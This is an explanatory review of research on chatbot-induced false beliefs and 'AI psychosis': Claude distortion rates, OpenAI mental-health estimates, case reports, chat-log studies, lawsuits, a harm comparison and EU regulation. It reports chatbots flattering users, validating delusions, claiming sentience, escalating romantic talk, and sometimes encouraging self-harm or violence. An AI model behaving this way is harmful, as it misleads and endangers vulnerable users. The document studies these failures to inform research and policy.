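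The rate rose partly because people were discussing more personal subjects, but it also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. If a better model makes fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will click thumbs-down on a broken spreadsheet formula, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback even if nothing about them has changed.

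Users rated risky conversations above average, even when there were visible signs that they had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, because those users often said they regretted it. This suggests that people notice when a message they sent was a mistake but not when a belief they have adopted is false.

High approval does not show that users preferred the distortion itself, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more accurate reply. In a separate test on 360 invented prompts, Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies. This changed the share of risky replies little, which suggests that the preference model did not favor them as users appeared to, but did not screen them out either.

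### Why the rates could be too low or too high

The 0.048% figure probably underestimates how often people come away with false beliefs. The researchers can see a changed belief in a transcript only if the user mentions it there. Suppose a chatbot's reply convinces Dana that her brother owes her an apology, and she stops speaking to him. The researchers' method would miss this unless she went back to the same conversation and mentioned it. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss a belief that grew a little in each of 20 chats. For these reasons, they describe their figures for visible harm as a likely lower bound.

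The first filter also missed some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. If it removed cases of severe reality distortion at the same rate, the true figure would be only slightly higher, at about 0.086% instead of 0.076%.

Errors by the larger model could matter much more. The researchers compared its ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales with a person's. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of the 350 comparisons and were within one level in 96%. That is good agreement for such a vague subject, but severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate could greatly distort their count. If the model had wrongly rated 1% of the other 110,233 conversations as severe, that would be about 1,100 false positives, nearly as many as all the severe conversations it reported.

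Nobody knows whether its error rate was that high. It can't have been wrong every time, because the summaries describe groups of conversations in which Claude plainly told people that they were prophets or the targets of organised stalking. The check on visible distortion was even weaker, because the researchers adjusted their instructions until the model gave the right answer on a handful of real examples. They reasonably argue that a model prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations, but this can't rule out a few hundred mistakes among 1.5 million.

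Fiction causes another kind of error. A user who writes a story with Claude about a man pursued by spies may want Claude to confirm the man's every suspicion. Some summaries in the study mention roleplay, and one group of conversations rated for the user's vulnerability consisted of long fictional scenes about trauma. The model that rated the conversations also sometimes reversed the roles, counting people who made Claude call them "Master" among those who treated Claude as an authority. The clearest mistakes concern vulnerability and authority rather than false beliefs, but the model may also confuse fiction with fact when it rates false beliefs.

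The errors could be large in either direction, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude. Severe cases are probably much rarer than one in a hundred conversations with Claude, but there is no good reason to prefer 0.076% to, say, 0.03% or 0.2%. The rate of lasting harm is more uncertain, because most of it would happen after the conversation ends. To estimate it better, researchers would need to interview users afterwards and compare their beliefs with the facts.

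### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI has published figures on something different, its users' mental health. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations in the medical sense, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some people may belong to both groups.

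Platformer calculated that 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users at the time came to 560,000 people a week. The estimate for attachment comes to 1.2 million.

The 0.07% and the 0.076% from the Claude study measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who seemed to be ill, whatever ChatGPT said to them, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and some people who have them use ChatGPT, so OpenAI's figure can't show how many people became ill or got worse because of it. It may also leave out people whose only symptom is a single delusion, which OpenAI treats as a less severe sign.

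Estimating the harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT encouraged these users' false beliefs. OpenAI did not publish that rate for real conversations. It said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but how many remained depends on how many there were before. Such replies are also hard to judge. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

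OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve, and explains why rare conditions are hard to count. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, testing 10,000 people will probably find the one who is ill, but it will also flag about 100 who are healthy. A company that searches hundreds of millions of conversations for signs of psychosis has the same problem.

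Attachment to a chatbot may make epistemic harm more likely, although a person can be very fond of a chatbot and still know what is true. Among the Claude conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion of any kind, visible signs that distortion had occurred were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is only a correlation, and people who are lonely or unwell may be more prone to both attachment and false beliefs.

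OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and described new ways of testing long conversations, but gave no new estimates of how many users show these signs. If the October rates still held, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would have shown signs of strong attachment. The rates may well have changed, because the models and their users have changed since October.

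## What happens in the most severe cases?

Company estimates suggest how many users may be in serious trouble, but not how they got there. Researchers have reconstructed how it happened from case reports, donated chat logs, interviews and hospital records. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people whose trouble someone had already noticed, so it can't show how often similar conversations end harmlessly.

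The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Most involve delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. Some of the people affected have a psychotic illness, and others had no previous psychiatric diagnosis.

### A woman searching for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, called Ms. A, who had worked with language models and understood them well. She had never had psychosis or mania, though she took a prescription stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

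Ms. A began using GPT-4o while on call and 36 hours short of sleep. She gave it mundane tasks, but she also asked it about her brother, a software engineer who had been dead for three years. She wanted to know whether he had left an AI copy of himself for her to discover.

During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces of him online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. As she became more convinced she could reach him, it reassured her that she wasn't crazy.

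Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and confused, and believed she could communicate with her brother. Antipsychotic medication cleared the delusions, but they returned three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and resumed long conversations with the chatbot, and she had recently slept badly again. She was hospitalized again, for a shorter time.

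Ms. A came up with the idea about her brother herself, and the chatbot gave her reasons to keep believing it. Its accurate warning did little good among so many encouraging replies.

When doctors suspect that a drug is causing a reaction, they check whether the symptoms stop when the patient comes off it and return when the patient takes it again. Ms. A's relapse resembles a positive result on this test, but her medication, stimulant use and sleep had all changed along with her chatbot use, and any of these could have contributed to the relapse.

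### Nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such conversations. The researchers collected logs through an online survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them, and through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. Journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions.

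That left 19 people and 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a minority must have been very long.

After reading samples of the logs, the team settled on 28 codes, or yes-or-no labels for things a message might contain. They cover sycophancy, delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, talk of suicide or violence, and users' statements about isolation or mental illness. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled every message, with the three before it as context.

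| What the message contains | Share |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
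| Chatbot shows any sign of sycophancy | Over 70% or over 80% of chatbot messages |

The paper gives two figures for sycophancy, over 80% in its introduction and over 70% in its results. The figure in the results averages the rates across participants, so that the heaviest users don't dominate. Both figures may overstate how flattering the chatbots were, because the paper counts restating what someone said as a sign of sycophancy, and good listeners do that too. The 37.5% figure is more worrying. In one of those messages, the chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

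To check the model's labels, members of the team rated 560 messages themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the model and their majority view, so the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, though both levels were only moderate. The model did barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08, at judging whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities.

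Errors like these could change the counts noticeably. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which uses logs from the same project, reports that people agreed with the model on about two-thirds of the user messages it labelled delusional. The model identified 80% of the messages people considered delusional. If those rates held throughout the logs, the true share of delusional user messages would be about 13%.

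About half of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light, and about half had discussed whether AI was sentient. Four believed they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a living version of a character.

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and all 19 treated it as a person. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. These messages may prolong conversations, but users who are already absorbed are probably also more likely to express romantic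 interest.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines how users and chatbots influenced each other from one message to the next. A delusional message from the user made a delusional reply much more likely, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two turns it was larger. The strongest influence overall was the chatbot's on its own later messages, since it tended to keep endorsing delusions once it had started.

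Sycophancy alone would not produce that last pattern. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulations would validate a new view as soon as the user changed her mind, while the real ones seem to have stuck to their own earlier replies as well as following the user. If so, a chatbot could keep arguing for a delusion after the user had begun to doubt it. However, the analysis shows only that earlier messages predict later ones. That could happen without either side influencing the other if the conversation stays on a delusional subject for hours.

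Moore and colleagues also looked at how chatbots responded when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. In the violent cases, they discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by mistake, since that is the rate for discouragement. These rates come from few messages and perhaps only a handful of people, so another sample could produce quite different rates.

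*DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that current models still behave in ways typical of these conversations.

### How people describe it afterwards

Chat logs don't show what else was happening in a person's life. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Participants often began with practical work and moved on to emotional support, role-play or long collaborations on ambitious theories. The topics included astrophysics, cryptography and metaphysics, where a layperson can't easily tell a discovery from nonsense. The chatbot praised their ideas, and some came to treat it as an intellectual authority.

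Some users acted on their beliefs by publicising their work, contacting strangers or trying to patent an invention. They described lost sleep, lost money and damaged relationships. Some also dismissed the concerns of family and others around them, who might have helped them notice the error. PsyPost retells a similar case from *Rolling Stone*, in which a teacher's long-time partner came to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor that urged him to outgrow his human relationships.

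Looking back, one participant said, "I was just wrong". Another told Yang and colleagues, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them." One had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

People may find it easier to give up a false belief if events can disprove it. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old ChatGPT user who went to the beach for a sunset date with a writer called Aven, who never came. A missed meeting can show that such a belief is false, but a theory about the nature of consciousness may never be tested this way.

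Yang and colleagues recruited from an online community for people with these experiences, so their participants had all come to think that something had gone wrong. Someone who still believes in their discovery would be unlikely to join such a community. Many of the participants had also given their logs to Moore and colleagues, so the interviews help to confirm what happened to those people but add few new cases.

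### What hospital records show

Medical records can include people who would never join a support group. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues, who found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed.

The most informative search so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched patient records from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT". They kept only records that were about AI and in which the main diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes on the remaining 73 patients and sorted the patients into groups.

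| Group | Patients | Share in their first episode of psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, with no evidence of chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
| Chatbot use with no apparent effect on the psychosis | 17 | 18% |

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a total of 215,712 mental health patients in the period, so the 28 linked cases are 0.013% of them, or about one in 7,700. This share is probably too low, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentioned it or the clinician asked. The total also includes people with no psychotic illness, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher.

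The large share of first episodes is the study's most useful clue. Age could explain part of it, since younger people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode. But the 17 patients in the last group also used chatbots, and only three of them (17.6%) were in a first episode, according to a Korean article by Lee (2026), *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. A chatbot will supply answers at any hour. Doctors may also question new patients more thoroughly and so record more chatbot use in first episodes.

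Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers link this to the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that link, because many more people were using chatbots by then and clinicians had begun to hear and ask about AI psychosis.

Some psychiatrists have seen little sign of a problem. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Harvard (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. His experience fits the Vanderbilt finding of a rate of one case in 7,700 patients. At that rate, a psychiatrist could work for years without seeing a case.

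### Does the chatbot create the delusion?

In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. A chatbot might create a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, speed up or worsen an illness that had already begun, or only supply the theme for a delusion the person would have had anyway.

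The best evidence that chatbots can create delusions comes from people with no history of them. One is Ms. A. Another is a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who talked to a chatbot for more than 300 hours, according to a press account cited in *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also showed in a randomised experiment that a chatbot can raise belief in conspiracy theories, although such beliefs are usually much easier to change than delusions.

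Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, so having no psychiatric history doesn't show that a person would have stayed well without the chatbot. The Vanderbilt raters thought the chatbot had triggered new symptoms in only three of the 28 linked cases.

Even a detailed record of what came first may not show whether a chatbot caused a user's symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Over the previous three months, she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had cold symptoms, confusion and total insomnia for a week, and she had a mild fever and a racing heart. A physical illness could have caused some or all of her symptoms.

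The view that chatbots worsen an existing problem has better support. The Vanderbilt raters put 18 of the 28 linked cases in this category. In *Technological folie à deux* (2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues suggest that this happens through a feedback loop like the one in Chandra and colleagues' simulations. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.

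Dohnány and colleagues think that people with psychosis are at greater risk from this loop because they tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. Many are also isolated, so fewer people are around to disagree. Two of the authors have seen similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

Researchers tested whether a user and a chatbot can increase each other's paranoia by simulating 300 conversations of ten turns each about a troubling event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot whose manner ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This feedback loop can therefore occur between two language models, but no person took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot what manner to adopt.

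In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues proposed a more detailed version, which they call an amplification spiral. They suggest that three features of chatbots combine to produce it: copying the user's way of speaking, generating material that fits the user's own life and ideas, and sycophancy. They illustrate the second feature with press reports about a man named Soelberg, who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A friend who just agreed with him could not have produced so much personal "evidence". The psychiatrists present the spiral as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet shown that the three features work together to produce it.

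Chatbots may also be one cause among several. *Playing with the dials of belief* notes that people in the reported cases often had a history of unstable mood, insomnia or isolation, and that some were taking stimulants. Emerging mania may itself cause a person to sleep little and talk to a chatbot all night. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

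The third possibility, that AI only supplies the theme of a delusion, has precedents. In 1919, a well-known account of schizophrenia described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients had delusions about radio, television and satellites. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) make the same point about AI, arguing that delusions often reflect a society's preoccupations. The strongest evidence is the second group at Vanderbilt, the 28 patients who had delusions about AI without any sign that they had talked to a chatbot. If a patient like that also used a chatbot, a doctor could easily mistake the theme for the cause.

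Different explanations could be right for different patients. The theme explanation is weakest when the chatbot suggested new content, as it reportedly did with the receipt. It also doesn't explain why first episodes were so much more common among patients whose psychosis the raters linked to chatbot use. Chatbots probably make some illnesses worse, especially in their early stages, but nobody has shown that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise stay well.

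### A study that could settle it

A direct experiment would assign some people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, which *The Dynamics of Delusion* rightly rules out as unethical. Researchers could instead recruit people who already use chatbots heavily, some with early signs of psychosis and some without, and randomly give half of them a version designed to question delusional ideas and encourage breaks. The others would keep their usual chatbot, so nobody would face a greater risk than before. Clinicians who didn't know which version each person had would assess everyone regularly for a year or more and treat anyone who became ill.

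The three explanations predict different results:

| What ordinary chatbots do | Expected result with the safer chatbot |
|---|---|
| Create delusions | Fewer new delusions among people who began without symptoms |
| Speed up or worsen an illness | Later or milder episodes among people who began with early symptoms |
| Supply the theme | Just as many delusions, and just as severe, but fewer of them about AI |

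The first prediction would be the hardest to test, because few healthy people develop psychosis in any one year and the trial would need a very large number of them. If a company changed its default model for some users months before others, researchers could use hospital records to compare new cases of psychosis between the two groups, provided the company told them who had which model. Dated chat logs, matched to medical records, would be easier to obtain. They could show whether an idea appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, but the user might have had the idea for weeks before typing it.

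### Deaths and lawsuits

One of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. They had come to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide. Stein-Erik Soelberg, the man with the receipt, killed his mother and himself in August 2025. According to press reports cited by Augustin and colleagues, ChatGPT had suggested that his mother's anger about a printer was consistent with someone "protecting a surveillance asset". The records suggest that a chatbot encouraged some of the beliefs that preceded these deaths, but they don't show whether the deaths would have happened without it.

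Two of the best-known deaths are less clearly cases of delusion. Sewell Setzer III, 14, died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and his mother sued Character.AI. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Public discussion of these cases has focused more on emotional dependence and on how chatbots respond to suicidal users than on false beliefs.

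In November 2025, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Moore and colleagues report that the suits include allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The following month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The lawsuits and the letter contain accusations, not findings.

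A settlement would leave the accusations untested. A verdict against a company would carry more weight, but a court could find the product carelessly designed without resolving the medical dispute. As of June 2026, Augustin and colleagues knew of no reported case establishing that a chatbot had caused someone's delusions. The lawsuits could still produce useful evidence, because courts can order companies to hand over complete chat logs, which researchers have so far had to get from volunteers.

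## How do these harms compare with physical ones?

Most people would agree that a death is worse than a false belief about a family lunch. It is harder to say whether a few deaths are worse than a very large number of false beliefs, and no survey of experts or the public seems to have asked. Nearly all the experts who answered Ye and colleagues' survey called sycophancy a significant problem, but that doesn't show how they would weigh it against injuries. What researchers know about each kind of harm allows a rough comparison:

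| Measure | Physical harm | Epistemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From a bruise to death | From a wrong date to a psychotic delusion |
| Frequency | No reliable rate; reported deaths are few compared with the number of users | No reliable rate of lasting harm; signs of a distorted belief in about one in 2,000 conversations with Claude |
| Reversibility | Death is permanent, but many injuries heal | Often reversible, if someone corrects the belief |
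| How soon the victim notices | Usually at once | Late or never |
| Proof of cause | The damage is easy to show, but the chatbot's part in it is not | The damage is hard to show in one person, but experiments can show it across groups |
| Spread to others | Rare, except through violence | Possible whenever people talk, post or vote, but with little evidence so far |

The entry on reversibility needs qualification. In the conspiracy experiments, an immediate correction more than undid the chatbot's effect, and most of the effect of a persuasive conversation had gone after ten months. But people can't correct an error that nobody has noticed, and they may act on it in the meantime. If Dana stops speaking to her brother for five years and then finds out that she shouted first, correcting her belief won't restore the lost time.

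People are slow to notice epistemic harm because a false belief feels the same as a true one. Most of the students who used chatbots to repair faulty programs didn't notice that one of the chatbots was more agreeable. Some physical harm, such as gradual poisoning, is also slow to appear, but people usually see a doctor eventually because of pain or illness.

There is better evidence that chatbots can mislead people than that they increase the number of deaths. Researchers can randomly assign people to a flattering chatbot and measure their beliefs, but they could never run such an experiment on deaths. Neither effect is easy to prove for one person. After a suicide, a coroner can establish how the person died, but the dispute is about what led to the decision.

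The concern that false beliefs spread is stronger than the evidence for it. People whom a chatbot had persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post in support of it. But a single false belief can still seriously harm someone else, for instance if a witness's altered memory helps to convict an innocent person.

### Physical harm that begins with a belief

A chatbot that just writes text can cause physical harm only if someone acts on what they read, so many physical harms from chatbots begin as epistemic ones. For example, a cancer patient may give up chemotherapy because a chatbot supported an alternative treatment. 42 US Attorneys General (2025) listed deaths, poisonings, domestic violence and hospital admissions for psychosis in a letter to chatbot companies. For poisoning, they cited a medical report about a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium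 bromide after consulting ChatGPT.

A chatbot can also contribute to a death without misleading anyone, for example by encouraging a person who is already suicidal. Physical problems can also lead to false beliefs, as lack of sleep may have done for Ms. A, who thought she could reach her dead brother. The European Commission warns in its guidelines on banned uses of AI that physical, psychological and financial harms often occur together and make one another worse.

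Epistemic and physical harms overlap, which makes it easy to count the same harm twice. If a man dies because he believed what a chatbot told him about his medicine, one analyst may record a physical harm and another an epistemic harm, and each will find their own category more serious. It is clearer to compare the deaths with false beliefs that never lead to physical injury. Measures that stop chatbots from validating dangerous beliefs should reduce both, so ranking them matters mainly when a company or regulator has to choose which to prioritize.

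### Ten thousand false beliefs for each death

Suppose that in some period one user in ten million dies because of a chatbot, and one in a thousand gains a lasting false belief that causes no physical harm. These numbers are invented. Among a billion users, there would be 100 deaths and a million false beliefs, or 10,000 false beliefs for each death.

Which total is worse depends on how bad each false belief is. If each death costs the victim 40 years of life, or about 14,600 days, the break-even point is:

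14,600 days ÷ 10,000 false beliefs ≈ 1.5 days per false belief

So the two totals are equal if an average false belief is as bad for the person as losing a day and a half of life. A mistake about who shouted first is probably less bad than that if it has no consequences, and far worse if Dana loses her brother over it.

The average could hide large differences in how much harm each false belief does. Suppose that 9,900 of the 10,000 false beliefs are trivial and 100 change someone's life. If the trivial ones count as no harm, the totals are equal when each of the other 100 is as bad as losing 146 days, or nearly five months. A false belief that ends a good marriage might well be that bad.

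Health economists estimate weights like these by asking people to choose, for instance, between saving one life and curing some number of people of an illness. Someone could ask the same kind of question about false beliefs, but the answers would depend heavily on which belief the question described. The comparison also depends on the assumed frequencies. If only one user in 100,000 gained a lasting false belief, there would be 100 such users for each death instead of 10,000.

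Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add up the harms at all. T. M. Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, suffering painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what Jones suffers. On that reasoning, the user who dies has a stronger claim to protection than any of the 10,000, and their number doesn't matter.

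Alastair Norcross defends adding up small harms, and points out that people already accept some deaths in exchange for small benefits to many. A country could save lives by lowering its speed limit, but most people would rather arrive sooner. If that is acceptable, it is hard to insist that no number of small harms could outweigh a death.

One can also avoid adding up harms to different people by asking what a single user would choose in advance. People accept roughly a one-in-ten-million risk of death when they drive ten or twenty miles, so a user might sensibly care more about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a lasting false belief. But this argument works only if everyone faces the same odds, and they don't. Someone who is suicidal or developing psychosis probably faces a much higher risk of physical harm than the average user, and could reasonably object to a policy based on the average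 user's choice.

A compromise, which seems the most defensible rule, is to let many smaller harms outweigh a death only if each is serious enough to be comparable with it. In the invented example, only the 100 life-changing beliefs would count, not the 9,900 trivial ones. The number of false beliefs that change someone's life, which nobody has measured, would then matter more than the total.

### Which should come first?

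The best argument for putting physical harm first is that people who die lose every chance to recover, change their minds or put things right. Dana can still apologise if she learns next year that she was wrong about the lunch.

Physical harm is also easier to measure, so a company can tell whether a safeguard has reduced it. Nearly everyone agrees that a suicide is terrible, but people disagree about which beliefs about religion, politics and diet are false. A regulator that fined companies for spreading false beliefs would have to rule on these disputes, and companies might stop their chatbots from discussing such topics at all to avoid being fined.

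The point about measurement is the weakest part of this case, because a harm's severity doesn't depend on how easy it is to count. If regulators act only on the harms they can count, companies have little reason to look for the others.

The opposing argument is that the known cases of epistemic harm could be a small share of the total, because almost nobody reports them. A death is officially recorded and the family asks how it happened, but a person who believes something false doesn't know there is anything to report, and may be grateful to the chatbot.

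Epistemic harm can also stop people from noticing other harms. Someone with a broken arm can tell that something is wrong and go to hospital, but someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that their chest pain is only stress may stay at home. Someone who has learned to dismiss their family's worries may not seek help even if their family, who are the most likely to notice, tell them that they seem ill.

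Companies have the same difficulty. They find faults partly through users' ratings, and users often rate misleading conversations highly.

This second argument is strongest for severe cases, in which people ignored relatives who might have helped them. There is little evidence that chatbots weaken ordinary users' ability to notice problems. In the three-week trial, a sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong. Even if people undercount a harm, it may still be small.

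Physical harm should come first when a company decides how its chatbot should respond to a user in danger. Researchers don't necessarily need to give it the same priority, since better estimates of how long false beliefs last, and what people do because of them, could change how epistemic and physical harms compare.

### When EU law counts a distorted belief

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 break the ban down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

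1. A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or someone uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

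The main harms that count are physical, psychological, financial and economic. A false belief can contribute to one of these harms, but it is not itself a harm. If Dana wrongly believes that her brother shouted first and does nothing about it, the third condition is not met. If she cuts him off because of it, the fourth condition still requires a significant effect, such as on her mental health.

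Her case might also fail the second condition. The European Commission says a system that incidentally hallucinates may not count as deceptive, especially if the provider has warned users about its limits, added safeguards, and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

Sycophancy could be easier to fit under the ban, because the provider need not have intended any manipulation. The guidelines say that a system can learn manipulative techniques when training on human feedback goes wrong, which resembles the usual explanation of sycophancy. But if the manipulation is incidental, a provider that has taken appropriate precautions is not in breach. A well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water would be in breach if a heart attack is a foreseeable result and the provider has done too little to prevent it.

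The Commission draws a similar contrast to the table above, saying that physical harm often has immediate and irreversible consequences, while psychological harm can build up unnoticed and is harder to measure. It still allows psychological harm to count, but asks regulators to judge it case by case.

Under the guidelines, regulators may also consider how many people a system affects, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible, but "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". A million trivial false beliefs would therefore not add up to a harm that meets the threshold, though serious harms could count for more when they affect many people.

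A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

European consumer law comes closer to treating a distorted belief as a wrong in itself. Authorities need only show that a misleading commercial practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and even accurate information can be misleading because of how a company presents it. The law could cover a chatbot that selects facts misleadingly to sell a product, but not one that misleads Dana about her family.

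Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can choose to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

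The code defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and the definition does not mention injury. The code also lists public mental health and false content among the examples of risks that companies should consider. Its incident-reporting rules are narrower. Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has 15 days to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This rule would not require a company to report a false belief that led to none of these.

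### What Google and OpenAI track

Google and OpenAI have each published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. To reach it, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations. That alone is not enough, because the threshold also requires that the changes could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

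Google recommends the same level of security against theft for a model capable of dangerous manipulation as for one that could greatly assist a cyberattack. It argues against stricter security partly because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. That argument is reasonable for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but less reassuring for private conversations, where nobody else sees what the chatbot writes.

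Google also has a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, covering harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such threshold for manipulation, although it may add more thresholds. Its researchers have begun to measure manipulation. In an experiment described in Google DeepMind (2026), they compared the attitudes and behaviour of people an AI had tried to steer with those of a comparison group without AI.

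OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk but stopped. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

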